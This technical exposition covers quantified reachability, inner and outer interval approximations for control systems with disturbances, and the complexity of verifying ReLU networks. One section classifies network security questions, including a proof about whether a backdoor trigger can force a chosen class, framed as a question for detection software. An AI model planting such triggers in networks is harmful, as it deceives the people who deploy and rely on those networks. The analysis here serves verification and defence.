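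"∃t (A and B)" is stronger than "(∃t A) and (∃t B)", whereas the two would be equivalent with ∀ in place of ∃. The difference affects every problem in which several outputs depend on the same existentially quantified variable. Goubault and Putot also ran the queries for an inner approximation. The queries for single coordinates took 2.2, 17.1 and 0.06 seconds, but the joint query timed out again, as did a joint query with small tolerances on y and θ.

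### Flows are rarely polynomials

Tarski's method accepts formulas built from addition, multiplication, equality and order. The flow of a differential equation can seldom be written this way, even for very simple systems. The flow of ẋ = -x is x0·e^(-t), and the vehicle's flow contains sines and cosines of the heading. Casagrande, Dreossi and Piazza (2013) state in *Approximated Symbolic Computations over Hybrid Automata* that such dynamics can be expressed in Tarski's theory whenever their exact or approximate solutions are polynomials.

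An approximation can still give guaranteed results if the formula includes a bound on its error. For example, the states of ẋ = -x at t = 0.5 are c·x0, where x0 is in [1, 2] and c = e^(-0.5). If we know only that c lies between 0.605 and 0.625, the formula can use those bounds in place of the exact value.

- Outer approximation: ∃x0 ∃c, z = c·x0 gives [0.605, 1.25].
- Inner approximation: ∀c ∃x0, z = c·x0 gives [0.625, 1.21].

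Quantifying an error variable with ∃ gives an outer approximation, and quantifying it with ∀ gives an inner one. The true set, about [0.607, 1.213], lies between the two. Even exact quantifier elimination then produces an enclosure rather than the exact set, because it is applied to a formula that only approximates the original.

In the vehicle's formula, the true error also depends on t, although the inner query puts the ∀ for the error before ∃t. This order is sound for a single output, because if one time works for the largest possible error and another for the smallest, then by continuity some time between them works for the true error. With several outputs, the same time has to work for all of them, so this argument no longer suffices.

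The bound on the error also has to be correct. The polynomial that Goubault and Putot used for x allows an error of at most 1.31 × 10⁻⁷ t², which is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ at t = 0.5. This bound is too small, because a vehicle that starts from x = 0 with θ0 = a = 0.01 and no disturbance reaches x = 0.49996 at that time, while the polynomial gives 0.5. The interval for x is still correct, since the vehicle gets furthest with θ = 0, where the polynomial has no error. But even if Mathematica had finished, a joint answer based on this polynomial would not have been guaranteed.

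Hybrid automata, which follow one set of equations until a switch and another set after it, add a further problem. With suitable polynomial flows, a formula can describe what such a system can reach within a fixed number of switches, and elimination tools can decide that formula. Casagrande and colleagues did this for a railroad crossing, using Redlog and QEPCAD. Without a limit on the number of switches, there is a separate formula for each number, and no algorithm can decide reachability for all hybrid automata.

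### ReLU networks and linear arithmetic

For a ReLU neuron with input s and output y, the equation y = max(0, s) means

(y = s and s ≥ 0) or (y = 0 and s ≤ 0).

Since the weights are fixed, a whole network can be written as a formula that combines linear equations and inequalities, with size proportional to that of the network. If the requirement is also linear, the combined formula belongs to linear real arithmetic, and cylindrical algebraic decomposition is unnecessary.

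What remains is a problem of counting cases. Each neuron is either active or inactive, so N neurons have up to 2^N patterns. For a fixed pattern the network is an affine function, and linear programming can answer questions about it quickly. The exact set can even be too large to write down. Consider a layer of two neurons that computes

T(x) = 2·max(0, x) - 4·max(0, x - 1/2),

which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second. After L such layers in a row, the output has 2^(L-1) peaks, and the inputs with an output of at least 1/2 form that many separate intervals. Twenty layers have only 40 neurons but give 524,288 intervals.

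Complexity theory measures how much harder alternating quantifiers make such questions. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and co-NP contains those for which every "no" has one. These two classes form the first level of the polynomial hierarchy, whose higher levels allow more alternations. Σ2 contains problems of the form "there is a short string such that for all short strings a quick test succeeds", and Π2 contains those of the form "for all short strings there is a short string such that a quick test succeeds". Each further alternation gives the next level, Σ3 and Π3, and so on. Membership in a class puts an upper bound on a problem's difficulty. A problem in the class is complete if every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, which makes it as hard as any of them.

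Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that the quantifier prefix of a statement in linear real arithmetic determines which level of the polynomial hierarchy the decision problem belongs to. His result covers statements with k alternating blocks of quantifiers over real variables, followed by linear constraints with rational coefficients. For each fixed k, deciding such statements is complete for Σk if the first block is ∃, and for Πk if it is ∀.

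The theorem concerns statements without free variables. To test whether a point belongs to a solution set, we substitute its coordinates and decide the resulting statement. To test whether the set is nonempty, we instead put ∃x in front of the formula. For the robust input set {x | ∀p, f(x, p) ∈ G}, with f a ReLU network and G given by linear inequalities, testing one x is therefore in co-NP, and deciding whether any robust x exists is in Σ2.

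### Wurm's classification of network properties

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) applies Sontag's theorem to questions about the security of neural networks. The neuron values are extra variables in the formula, but they add no quantifier alternations, because the inputs determine them and each can be quantified in the same block as the input it depends on. If all quantified variables are inputs or perturbations of inputs, the quantifier prefix directly gives a level of the hierarchy that contains the problem.

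Completeness does not follow in this way, because Sontag's theorem covers all linear formulas with a given prefix, and a particular network property produces only some of them, which could be easier to decide. Each completeness result therefore needs its own proof. The table gives Wurm's results for ReLU networks.

| Question | Prefix | Belongs to | Complete for that class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can some input produce a given kind of output? | ∃x | NP | Yes |
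| Do all inputs keep the output within bounds? | ∀x | co-NP | Yes |
| Does every input have a small perturbation that changes its class? | ∀x ∃τ | Π2 | Open |
| Does some trigger from a finite alphabet force a chosen class? | ∃τ ∀x | Σ2 | Yes |
| The same with a real-valued trigger | ∃τ ∀x | Σ2 | Open |
| Can errors in the weights cause an unsafe output? | ∃θ ∃x | ∃ℝ | Yes, if two connections may share a weight |
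| Can changed real-valued weights make every output safe? | ∃θ ∀x | ∃∀ℝ | Open |

The third row is the claim that a network can be attacked at every input in a set. Wurm concludes that certifying this is harder than certifying robustness at one input, but the problem's membership in Π2 does not prove that. The problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, because the set may contain a single input, and deciding whether one input can be attacked is already NP-hard.

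For triggers from a finite alphabet, such as a patch with a limited choice of pixel values, there is a full proof. Membership is the easier half, because one can guess the trigger, and checking that it works on all inputs is a problem in co-NP. For hardness, Wurm starts from statements of the form ∃u ∀v ψ(u, v) with Boolean variables, where ψ is the negation of a conjunction of m clauses. So ψ is true exactly when at least one clause fails. Wurm builds a network whose first output counts the satisfied clauses and whose second output is always m - 1/2. The trigger sets the variables u, and the rest of the input sets v. The second output is larger exactly when some clause fails, so a trigger forces the second class for all inputs exactly when its u makes ψ true for all v.

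The proof fails if the trigger may take any real value. In this network, setting an input to 1/2 makes a variable and its negation both count as false, which no true-or-false assignment can do. For example, every true-or-false value of u satisfies the single clause "u or not u", but the real trigger 1/2 does not, and it forces the second class. The real-valued problem is still in Σ2, but nobody has shown whether it is as hard as the finite-alphabet one. This matters for detection software because gradient-based trigger searches solve the real-valued problem. For the finite alphabet, no method can decide every case with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

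Uncertain weights make the problem nonlinear. If two connections in a row have unknown weights p and q and the input is 1, the output is pq. Wurm proves that the problem is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks whose neurons just pass on their input. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that can be translated into asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. With fixed weights, such a network computes an affine function, and linear programming solves the problem in polynomial time. With uncertain weights, the problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even when the allowed error of each weight shrinks as the network grows. The proof requires two connections to share a weight, as in convolutional networks. The complexity is unknown if every connection has its own independent interval.

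### What the refuted hypothesis leaves standing

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many statements about hard problems had relied on. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses with three entries each. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0. OpenAI's algorithm takes time 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))), up to a polynomial factor, and this exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, with a computer-checked proof.

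The completeness results above do not depend on the hypothesis. They rest on translations between problems, which remain valid however fast 3-SAT can be solved. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete network question would still prove P = NP, which remains an open question. The doubly exponential running time of cylindrical algebraic decomposition does not depend on the hypothesis either.

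Lower bounds on running time that assumed the hypothesis are no longer proven, though Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that this does not make them false. One such bound was that verifying a ReLU network with N neurons takes time exponential in N in the worst case. It followed from Wurm's translation, which turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with 4n + 2m + 1 neurons besides the inputs, because the hypothesis implied that 3-SAT takes exponential time even when m is proportional to n.

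The refutation does not provide a faster verifier. Fortnow points out that the new algorithm brings nothing new for problems such as Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same is probably true of networks, since their arithmetic would have to be translated bit by bit. The algorithm has no practical benefit for 3-SAT itself either, because, as Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

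A weaker assumption could replace the old one. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests that for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c). With Wurm's translation, this would also give a lower bound of 2^(N^d) for network verification, with a smaller exponent d.

### Partial tools

Some tools handle only a restricted class of formulas or give approximate answers. The solver dReal decides whether constraints over the real numbers have a solution, up to a chosen numerical resolution, and its extension dReach handles differential equations. According to Goubault and Putot in 2023, both are limited to formulas of the form ∃∀. They also do not compute a solution set, though they can help to check one. Negation turns a ∀∃ statement into an ∃∀ one, so statements with two quantifier blocks can at least be put into the form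 these tools accept. A tolerance after the disturbance requires the pattern ∃∀∃, which becomes ∀∃∀ under negation, and neither pattern has the form ∃∀.

Approximate quantifier elimination replaces the exact set with a collection of boxes. For a formula ∃x P(z, x) with bounded variables, the algorithm starts with one box that covers all values of z and x. It keeps a box if P holds everywhere in it and discards the box if P fails everywhere in it. Otherwise, it halves the box and tests each half, continuing until the boxes reach a chosen size. It also keeps undecided boxes of that size, unless a solver shows that they contain no solution. Dropping the x-coordinates of the remaining boxes gives an outer approximation of the set of z, and every point in it is within a chosen distance of the true set.

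The test on a whole box can use linear programming. For instance, x² - x is positive on [2, 3] because it equals (x - 2)² + 3(x - 2) + 2, where no term is negative on that interval. A linear program can search for the coefficients of such a sum. However, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

Equations also make inner approximation difficult. The pairs (z, x) with z = f(x) form a curve or surface without volume, so no box, however small, lies inside it. With a space tolerance of d, the condition becomes the inequality |z - f(x)| ≤ d, which defines a set that can contain boxes. An exact equation needs another kind of argument, such as the slope bounds from the first section.

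## Bounds for one output: the affine formula and its nonlinear extension

In the first section, bounds on the slope of x² - x gave an inner and an outer approximation of its range. A range is the solution of the simplest quantified reachability problem, in which every variable is quantified by ∃. Goubault and Putot extended the method to every quantifier prefix. They solve the problem exactly for affine functions, then bound how far the solution for a nonlinear function can differ from the affine one. This section covers only functions with a single output, since several outputs need an extra step to ensure that the same choice of each control works for all of them.

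### Widening and narrowing an interval

Let f(x1, ..., xq) = δ0 + δ1x1 + ... + δqxq, with every variable in [-1, 1]. Variables with other ranges can be rescaled. For example, a wind w in [-0.2, 0.2] can be written as 0.2x with x in [-1, 1].

Suppose we know, for each value of x1, the set of outputs z that satisfy the rest of the statement. If the prefix starts with ∃x1, z must belong to at least one of these sets, so the solution is their union. If it starts with ∀x1, z must belong to all of them, so the solution is their intersection.

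For an affine function, these sets are intervals of equal radius, and a change in x1 only shifts them. We can therefore work through a prefix such as ∃x1 ∀x2 ∃x3 from the last quantifier to the first:

1. With x1 and x2 fixed, ∃x3 gives every value within |δ3| of the centre δ0 + δ1x1 + δ2x2.
2. As x2 runs through [-1, 1], this interval slides by |δ2| in each direction. The values that belong to all its positions lie within |δ3| - |δ2| of δ0 + δ1x1. If |δ2| is larger than |δ3|, the two extreme positions do not overlap and nothing is left.
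3. As x1 runs through [-1, 1], the remaining interval slides by |δ1| in each direction. It moves continuously, so the union has no gaps and reaches |δ1| - |δ2| + |δ3| from δ0.

If a quantifier covers a whole block of variables, the same step applies to each of them in turn, and their absolute coefficients add up. For a block with the vector of coefficients Δ, this sum is the ℓ1 norm ‖Δ‖. The solution for ∃x1 ∀x2 ∃x3, where each symbol may now stand for a block, is

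δ0 ± (‖Δ1‖ - ‖Δ2‖ + ‖Δ3‖) if ‖Δ2‖ ≤ ‖Δ3‖, and the empty set otherwise.

For the moving point with a space tolerance d, the starting position and the control contribute 0.1 + 1, the wind contributes 0.2, and the tolerance contributes d. As before, the formula gives ±(0.9 + d) for d ≥ 0.2 and nothing for smaller d.

### The formula for any prefix

Now let the prefix be ∀x1 ∃x2 ... ∀x2n-1 ∃x2n, where every xi is a block. This covers prefixes that start with ∃ or end with ∀ as well, because one can add a dummy variable with coefficient 0. The solution is the interval around δ0 with radius

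(‖Δ2‖ - ‖Δ1‖) + (‖Δ4‖ - ‖Δ3‖) + ... + (‖Δ2n‖ - ‖Δ2n-1‖),

provided that for every l from 1 to n

‖Δ2l-1‖ ≤ ‖Δ2l‖ + (‖Δ2l+2‖ - ‖Δ2l+1‖) + ... + (‖Δ2n‖ - ‖Δ2n-1‖).

We compute the radius from right to left, adding for each ∃ and subtracting for each ∀, and the conditions require it to stay nonnegative at every step. If one of them fails, the set is empty, and a later ∃ cannot make it nonempty because a union of empty sets is empty.

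A positive total does not guarantee a nonempty set. Suppose that in ∃x1 ∀x2 ∃x3 the coefficients are 5, 2 and 1. The total is 5 - 2 + 1 = 4, but the set is empty because the disturbance x2 has a larger effect than x3, the only variable chosen after x2. The control x1 has the largest coefficient, but it cannot compensate for x2 because its value is already fixed. With the prefix ∀x2 ∃x1 ∃x3, the same coefficients give an interval of radius 4.

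For affine functions, then, the order of the quantifiers determines whether the set is empty, but does not otherwise affect its size. A controller that does not know the disturbance can reach the same targets as one that does, as long as the variables quantified after the disturbance can compensate for it. This is why the set for the moving point went from empty to [-1.1, 1.1] as soon as the tolerance reached 0.2.

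The order of the quantifiers does not matter for an inequality f ≥ c, whereas for an equation, as we saw, the ∃-player has to choose some of its variables after the disturbance is known. To satisfy the inequality, the ∃-player makes each of its terms as large as possible, the ∀-player makes each of its terms as small as possible, and neither needs to know the other's choice. Sharaya (2018), in *Quantifier-free descriptions for quantifier solutions to interval linear systems of relations*, proves this for systems of linear inequalities in which every coefficient has its own interval and quantifier.

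The formula takes one addition or subtraction per variable. Goubault and Putot tested their Julia program on random affine functions, and the largest case, with 2,000 variables and the pair ∀∃ repeated 1,000 times, took about 28 seconds. Sontag's theorem, by which every further alternation moves the decision problem up a level of the polynomial hierarchy, covers statements that may combine many linear constraints on the same variables with "and" and "or". The formula handles only a single equation in which each variable has its own interval, so its speed does not contradict the theorem.

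### Splitting a nonlinear function into increments

A product such as s(u + w), which appears as soon as the arrival time s may vary, is not affine. We can still write any function as a sum with one term per variable, by switching the variables on one at a time. For three variables,

f(x1, x2, x3) = f(0, 0, 0)
+ [f(x1, 0, 0) - f(0, 0, 0)]
+ [f(x1, x2, 0) - f(x1, 0, 0)]
+ [f(x1, x2, x3) - f(x1, x2, 0)].

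All terms on the right cancel except f(x1, x2, x3). Each bracket is the increment of one variable. In an affine function, the increment of xj is δjxj. In a nonlinear function, it may also depend on the variables before xj in the prefix, but not on those after it. Whoever chooses xj therefore knows its exact increment.

Because an increment may depend on earlier variables, its range is not fixed. We bound it from both sides. Let Ij be an interval that lies inside the range of the increment for all values of the earlier variables, and let Oj be an interval that contains the range for all those values. We can then replace the increment by a number αj chosen freely from one of the two intervals:

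- For an inner approximation, use Oj if xj has a ∀ and Ij if it has an ∃.
- For an outer approximation, use Ij if xj has a ∀ and Oj if it has an ∃.

An inner approximation assumes that disturbances have their largest possible effect and controls have their smallest. The output then becomes f(0, ..., 0) plus a sum of freely chosen numbers, so the problem is affine.

The intervals need not be symmetric around zero, so we keep track of both endpoints. Start from [0, 0] and go through the prefix from right to left. If the current interval is [a, b] and the next increment has the interval [p, q], then

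- ∃ turns it into [a + p, b + q],
- ∀ turns it into [a + q, b + p], or into the empty set if a + q is greater than b + p.

At the end, add f(0, ..., 0). As before, uncertainty about this value widens the outer approximation and narrows the inner one.

The easiest way to find Ij and Oj is to bound the absolute value of the partial derivative ∂f/∂xj. If it stays between L and U, then Ij = [-L, L] and Oj = [-U, U], by the argument given for one variable in the first section. The bounds have to hold for all values of x1, ..., xj, but the later variables can be fixed at 0, because the increment of xj does not involve them.

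### Why the result is guaranteed

The proof compares two games. In the real game, the players choose values of the variables. In the number game, they choose the numbers αj directly, and the ∃-player wins if f(0, ..., 0) plus the sum of these numbers equals z.

Let z be a point of the inner approximation. The ∃-player then has a winning strategy in the number game in which ∀-moves come from Oj and ∃-moves from Ij, and can use it in the real game. When the ∀-player chooses a value of xj, the resulting increment lies in Oj, so it is a legal move in the number game. The strategy then gives some number α from the next interval I. Since I lies inside the range of the next increment, the ∃-player can choose a value of the next variable that produces α. Once all variables have values, the increments add up to z - f(0, ..., 0), so f takes the value z. Hence z belongs to the true set.

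For the outer approximation, let z belong to the true set, so that the ∃-player has a winning strategy in the real game. The ∃-player can use this strategy to win the number game. When the opponent picks a number from Ij, some value of xj produces that number, and the ∃-player answers that value as it would in the real game. The answer produces an increment in the interval O for the variable the ∃-player sets, so the increment is a legal move. The numbers again add up to z - f(0, ..., 0), so z belongs to the outer approximation.

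The proof depends on the order of the increments. If we switched on x3 before x1, the increment of x1 would depend on x3, so its size would be unknown when x1 is chosen. Within a block of variables with the same quantifier, however, any order works, and we can choose the one that gives the tightest bounds.

If the outer approximation is empty, no output satisfies the requirement, and the designer needs to add a tolerance or a stronger control. An empty inner approximation does not prove this, because the bounds may have been too loose.

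### A worked function of three variables

Goubault and Putot illustrate the method in their course slides with

g(x1, x2, x3) = x1²/4 + (x2 + 1)(x3 + 2) + (x3 + 3)²

and the prefix ∃x1 ∀x2 ∃x3, all variables being in [-1, 1]. This function is simple enough to find the exact set by hand. For fixed x1 and x2, g increases with x3, from x1²/4 + x2 + 5 at x3 = -1 to x1²/4 + 3x2 + 19 at x3 = 1. The lower end is highest at x2 = 1 and the upper end is lowest at x2 = -1, so the intersection over x2 is [x1²/4 + 6, x1²/4 + 16]. Since x1²/4 takes every value from 0 to 0.25, the union over x1 is [6, 16.25].

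The slides give [6.25, 16.25] as an estimate from sampling. Using only x1 = -1 and x1 = 1 gives this interval but leaves out x1 = 0, where the lower end is smallest.

Now apply the slope bounds. At the reference point, g(0, 0, 0) = 11. Over the full box, the sizes of the three slopes are

- |x1/2|, between 0 and 0.5,
- |x3 + 2|, between 1 and 3,
- |x2 + 1 + 2(x3 + 3)|, between 4 and 10.

For the inner approximation, ∃x3 contributes its smallest effect and gives [-4, 4]. Then ∀x2 shrinks the interval by its largest effect, 3, at each end, leaving [-1, 1]. ∃x1 adds nothing, since its slope may be zero. Adding the value at the reference point, 11, gives [10, 12]. For the outer approximation, ∃x3 gives [-10, 10], ∀x2 shrinks this by only 1 at each end to [-9, 9], and ∃x1 widens it by 0.5 at each end to [-9.5, 9.5]. Adding 11 gives [1.5, 20.5].

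These are the intervals in the slides, and they are correct but loose. The inner one is about a fifth as wide as the true set, and the outer one is almost twice as wide.

The theorem allows better bounds because x3 can stay at 0 when we bound the increment of x2, which makes the slope |x3 + 2| exactly 2. The inner approximation then has radius 4 - 2 = 2 and the outer one has radius 0.5 - 2 + 10 = 8.5, so they improve to [9, 13] and [2.5, 19.5] without extra computation.

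We can tighten the bounds by treating the two sides of 0 separately. The slope in x3 lies between 6 and 10 when x3 is between 0 and 1, and between 4 and 8 when x3 is between -1 and 0. The increment of x3 therefore covers [-4, 6] and stays within [-8, 10]. Likewise, the increment of x1 stays within [0, 0.5]. The inner bound is now [9, 15] and the outer bound is [5, 19.5].

Finally, g is simple enough to find the exact ranges of the increments:

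- x1 adds x1²/4, which has the range [0, 0.25].
- x2 adds 2x2, which has the range [-2, 2].
- x3 adds x3² + (x2 + 7)x3, whose range is [-6 - x2, 8 + x2].

The last range is smallest at x2 = -1, where it equals [-5, 7], and largest at x2 = 1, where it equals [-7, 9]. So I3 = [-5, 7] and O3 = [-7, 9]. For the inner approximation, ∀x2 narrows [-5, 7] to [-3, 5], and ∃x1 widens this to [-3, 5.25]. Adding 11 gives [8, 16.25]. For the outer approximation, the same steps turn [-7, 9] into [-5, 7] and then [-5, 7.25], and adding 11 gives [6, 18.25].

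| Bounds on the increments | Inner approximation | Outer approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes over the full box | [10, 12] | [1.5, 20.5] |
| Slopes with later variables at 0 | [9, 13] | [2.5, 19.5] |
| The same, on each side of 0 separately | [9, 15] | [5, 19.5] |
| Exact ranges | [8, 16.25] | [6, 18.25] |
| Exact solution set | [6, 16.25] | [6, 16.25] |

All four enclosures come from the same theorem and the same formula for g. They differ only in how tightly we bounded the three increments.

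### Where the remaining error comes from

If both approximations are nonempty, the gap between them at each end is the sum of the differences between Oj and Ij over all variables, whatever their quantifiers. In the second row of the table, x1 contributes 0.5, x2 contributes nothing and x3 contributes 6, for a total of 6.5 at each end. Better bounds for x3 could therefore narrow the gap much more than better bounds for x1.

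For smooth functions, the gap shrinks with the square of the interval size, because a slope varies less over a shorter interval and the method multiplies it by a smaller radius. If the three variables of g only range over [-0.1, 0.1], the gap at each end falls from 6.5 to 0.065, while the radius of the set is still about 0.5. The method therefore works best for small uncertainties, and for large ones it helps to split some of the intervals.

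Even with exact ranges, the approximations in the example have some error because the method doesn't keep track of how x2 and x3 interact. The lower end of the true set comes from x2 = 1, where x3 can lower the output by 7, but the inner approximation uses a decrease of only 5 because I3 must hold for every x2. The upper end comes from x2 = -1, where x3 can raise the output by 7, but the outer approximation uses an increase of 9.

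One remedy is to replace f by a polynomial that keeps such interactions, or at least the slopes at the reference point, and to bound the remainder. In their slides, Goubault and Putot do this for ∀∃ problems with Taylor expansions. As with the error variable in the previous section, we quantify the remainder with ∀ for an inner approximation and with ∃ for an outer one. For g, the affine part at the origin is 11 + 2x2 + 7x3, and the affine formula gives 11 ± (7 - 2) = [6, 16] for it. Bounding the three terms of the remainder x1²/4 + x2x3 + x3² separately shows that it lies in [-1, 2.25]. Narrowing [6, 16] by this interval gives the inner approximation [8.25, 15], and widening it gives the outer approximation [5, 18.25]. Both are nearly as good as the results from exact increment ranges, but don't require computing those ranges.

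### The choice of reference point

The proof works for any reference point, not just the centre of the box, as long as we switch the variables from their reference values to their actual values in the order of the prefix. This choice matters for time tolerances. Consider again the moving point with position x0 + s(u + w), and fix the control at u = 1. The prefix is then ∃x0 ∀w ∃s ∈ [0, 1]. Against the worst wind, the point covers every position from x0 to x0 + 0.8, so the exact set is [-0.1, 0.9].

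If the reference time is s = 0, the wind has had no effect yet, so its increment is 0. The increment of s then runs from 0 to 1 + w. For every w, this range contains [0, 0.8] and stays within [0, 1.2]. If the reference time is s = 1, the wind's increment is w, which ranges over [-0.2, 0.2], and s can only move the point back.

| Reference time | Inner approximation | Outer approximation |
|---|---|---|
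| s = 0 | [-0.1, 0.9] | [-0.1, 1.3] |
| s = 0.5 | [0.1, 0.9] | [-0.1, 1.1] |
| s = 1 | [0.3, 0.9] | [-0.1, 0.9] |

The inner approximation is exact for s = 0 and the outer one for s = 1. Every row is valid, so we can take the union of the inner approximations and the intersection of the outer ones. Here, both equal the exact set.

If the control ranges over all of [-1, 1] and the reference time is s = 0.5, the inner approximation is empty, although the true set is [-0.9, 0.9]. The speed u + w can then be zero, so the interval I for s shrinks to the single point 0 and cannot absorb the wind's increment. But an inner approximation stays valid if we restrict the controls, as noted earlier, and we already obtained [-0.1, 0.9] with u = 1. By symmetry, u = -1 gives [-0.9, 0.1], and the union of the two is the whole true set. Choosing a few control values well can therefore improve the approximation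 more than sharper bounds on the slopes.

### From modal intervals to arbitrary prefixes

The method grew out of attempts to compute inner approximations with interval arithmetic. Kaucher arithmetic supplements ordinary intervals, called proper, with improper intervals, whose endpoints are reversed, such as [12, 8]. Modal interval theory instead attaches a quantifier to each interval. According to Sharaya, the two systems differ only in notation.

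Goldsztejn (2012), in *Modal Intervals Revisited Part 2*, explains the connection with quantifiers. A proper input interval stands for a variable with ∀, and an improper one for a variable with ∃. If the result is improper too, it is an inner approximation of the corresponding ∀∃ set. For example,

[-1, 1] + [12, 8] = [11, 9]

means that for every z in [9, 11] and every x in [-1, 1], there is a y in [8, 12] with x + y = z. The affine formula gives the same interval, 10 ± (2 - 1). If the disturbance is too strong, the order of the endpoints flips. For instance, [-3, 3] + [11, 9] = [8, 12] is proper, so it no longer guarantees any particular z. It only guarantees that for every x there are some y in [9, 11] and some z in [8, 12] that fit.

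This arithmetic has two limitations. The first is that a repeated variable can make the result false, whereas in ordinary interval arithmetic it only makes the result less precise. For example, evaluating x² - x with x = [3, 2] gives [9, 4] - [3, 2] = [7, 1]. Read as an inner approximation, this would mean that the function takes every value in [1, 7] on [2, 3], but its range there is [2, 6]. The mean-value extension avoids this problem by evaluating the function at one point and using Kaucher arithmetic only for the slope. In this example it gives 3.75 + [3, 5] × [0.5, -0.5] = [5.25, 2.25], which is the inner approximation [2.25, 5.25] from the first section. Goldsztejn proved that, for functions with one output, the error of this extension shrinks with the square of the interval widths.

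The second limitation is that the interpretation always puts every ∀ before every ∃, so it cannot express the prefix ∃∀∃. The order of an interval's endpoints records which quantifier a variable has, but not the quantifier's position in the prefix.

Research on reachability long kept to that one alternation. Goubault, Mullier and colleagues, in *Inner Approximated Reachability Analysis*, used Kaucher arithmetic to compute inner approximations of reachable sets of nonlinear systems. In 2019, Goubault and Putot applied the mean-value extension to robust reachable sets. For the prefix ∀x1 ∃x2, let r1 and r2 be the radii of the two intervals, c the centre of the box, and Li and Ui the bounds on the slope in xi. The result is then

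- f(c) ± (L2r2 - U1r1) for the inner approximation, if the bracket is not negative,
- f(c) ± (U2r2 - L1r1) for the outer approximation.

Their example was f = x1x2 with x1 in [3, 5] and x2 in [1, 3], for which the exact set is [5, 9]. Slope bounds over the full box gave an outer approximation of [4, 12] and an inner approximation containing only the point 8. If we fix x2 at its centre when bounding the slope in x1, that slope is exactly 2, and the inner approximation becomes [7, 9] and the outer one [5, 11]. The version of the theorem in the course slides includes this refinement. *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* (2021) later tightened the bounds with higher-order expansions, still for ∀∃ problems ("AE" stands for "all, exists").

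The older theorem is enough for the pattern ∃∀∃, because one can apply it to fixed values of the first variable and take the union. But for ∀∃∀∃, one has to intersect infinitely many such unions, so the bounds must hold uniformly over all earlier moves. The intervals Ij and Oj do by definition, which allowed Goubault and Putot to extend the theorem in 2023 to any number of alternations. Their version needs no improper intervals and, like the slope bounds in the first section, no explicit formula for f.

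Sharaya reports that A. Vatolin had already described the solutions of interval linear systems for general prefixes, though only for nonnegative unknowns. The journal version of the 2023 work, *Inner and outer approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems*, adds higher-order methods that give tighter results. For the inverse problem, where the input is free instead of the output, methods based on Kaucher arithmetic still allowed only one alternation and required f to be an explicit formula, which sometimes had to be rewritten. Goubault and colleagues removed both restrictions in 2026 by testing each box of inputs with the bounds for arbitrary prefixes.

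## Inner bounds for several outputs at once

A requirement usually concerns several outputs, such as a vehicle's position and heading. In that case, z = f(x) stands for one equation per output, and the scalar formulas can only treat these equations one at a time.

### Why a product of inner intervals can be wrong

The product of outer approximations for the individual outputs is an outer approximation of the joint set. The product of inner approximations may not be an inner approximation, because the individual outputs may rely on conflicting choices, as in the separate queries for the vehicle. For example, if f(x) = (x, x) with x in [-1, 1], each output takes every value in [-1, 1], but the joint set is only the diagonal of the square [-1, 1]².

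Goubault and Putot use a larger example, with all variables in [-1, 1] and the prefix ∃x1 ∀x2 ∃x3 ∃x4:

f1 = 2 + 2x1 + x2 + 3x3 + x4
f2 = -1 - x1 - x2 + x3 + 5x4

The affine formula gives 2 ± (2 - 1 + 4) = [-3, 7] for f1 and -1 ± (1 - 1 + 6) = [-7, 5] for f2. Each interval is the exact set for its own output, but the corner (7, 5) of their product cannot be reached. When x2 = -1, f1 = 7 requires x1 = 1, and when x2 = 1, f2 = 5 requires x1 = -1. The ∃-player has to choose x1 before seeing x2, so it cannot satisfy both.

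### Assigning each control to one output

The remedy is to let only one output rely on each control:

1. Assign every ∃-variable to exactly one output.
2. Write a separate problem for each output. The variables assigned to it keep their ∃. All other ∃-variables become ∀ and move in front of the remaining ∃-variables of their block. Disturbances keep their ∀.
3. Compute an inner approximation for each of these scalar problems.
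4. If none of them is empty, their product is an inner approximation of the joint set.

Each output thus treats the controls of the others as extra disturbances. If we assign x1 and x3 to f1, and x4 to f2, the two problems are

∃x1 ∀x2 ∀x4 ∃x3, z1 = f1
∀x1 ∀x2 ∀x3 ∃x4, z2 = f2

Working from right to left, we get a radius of 3 - 1 - 1 + 2 = 3 for f1 and 5 - 1 - 1 - 1 = 2 for f2, so the inner box is [-1, 5] × [-3, 1]. With m outputs, the computation takes about m times as long as a scalar problem.

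### How the separate choices come to agree

The two problems give separate rules for x3 and x4. Take the corner (5, 1) of the inner box, where the first problem requires x1 = 1. Solving each equation for its own variable gives the Skolem functions

x3 = (1 - x2 - x4)/3 and x4 = (3 + x2 - x3)/5.

Each rule depends on the value the other produces, so it is not obvious that both can hold at once. Here, solving the two equations together gives x3 = (1 - 3x2)/7 and x4 = (4 + 2x2)/7. Both values stay in [-1, 1] for every x2, so this is a complete strategy for reaching (5, 1).

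For nonlinear functions there may be no such formula, so the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous function from a box to itself maps at least one point to itself. In one dimension, this is true because the graph of a continuous function from [-1, 1] to [-1, 1] must meet the line y = x.

In *Robust under-approximations and application to reachability of non-linear control systems with disturbances*, Goubault and Putot give the argument for two controls and no disturbance. For a fixed target, the first problem yields a rule x1 = g1(x2) and the second a rule x2 = g2(x1). The function that sends (x1, x2) to (g1(x2), g2(x1)) maps the box of controls to itself. At a fixed point of this function, both rules hold, so (x1, x2) satisfies both equations.

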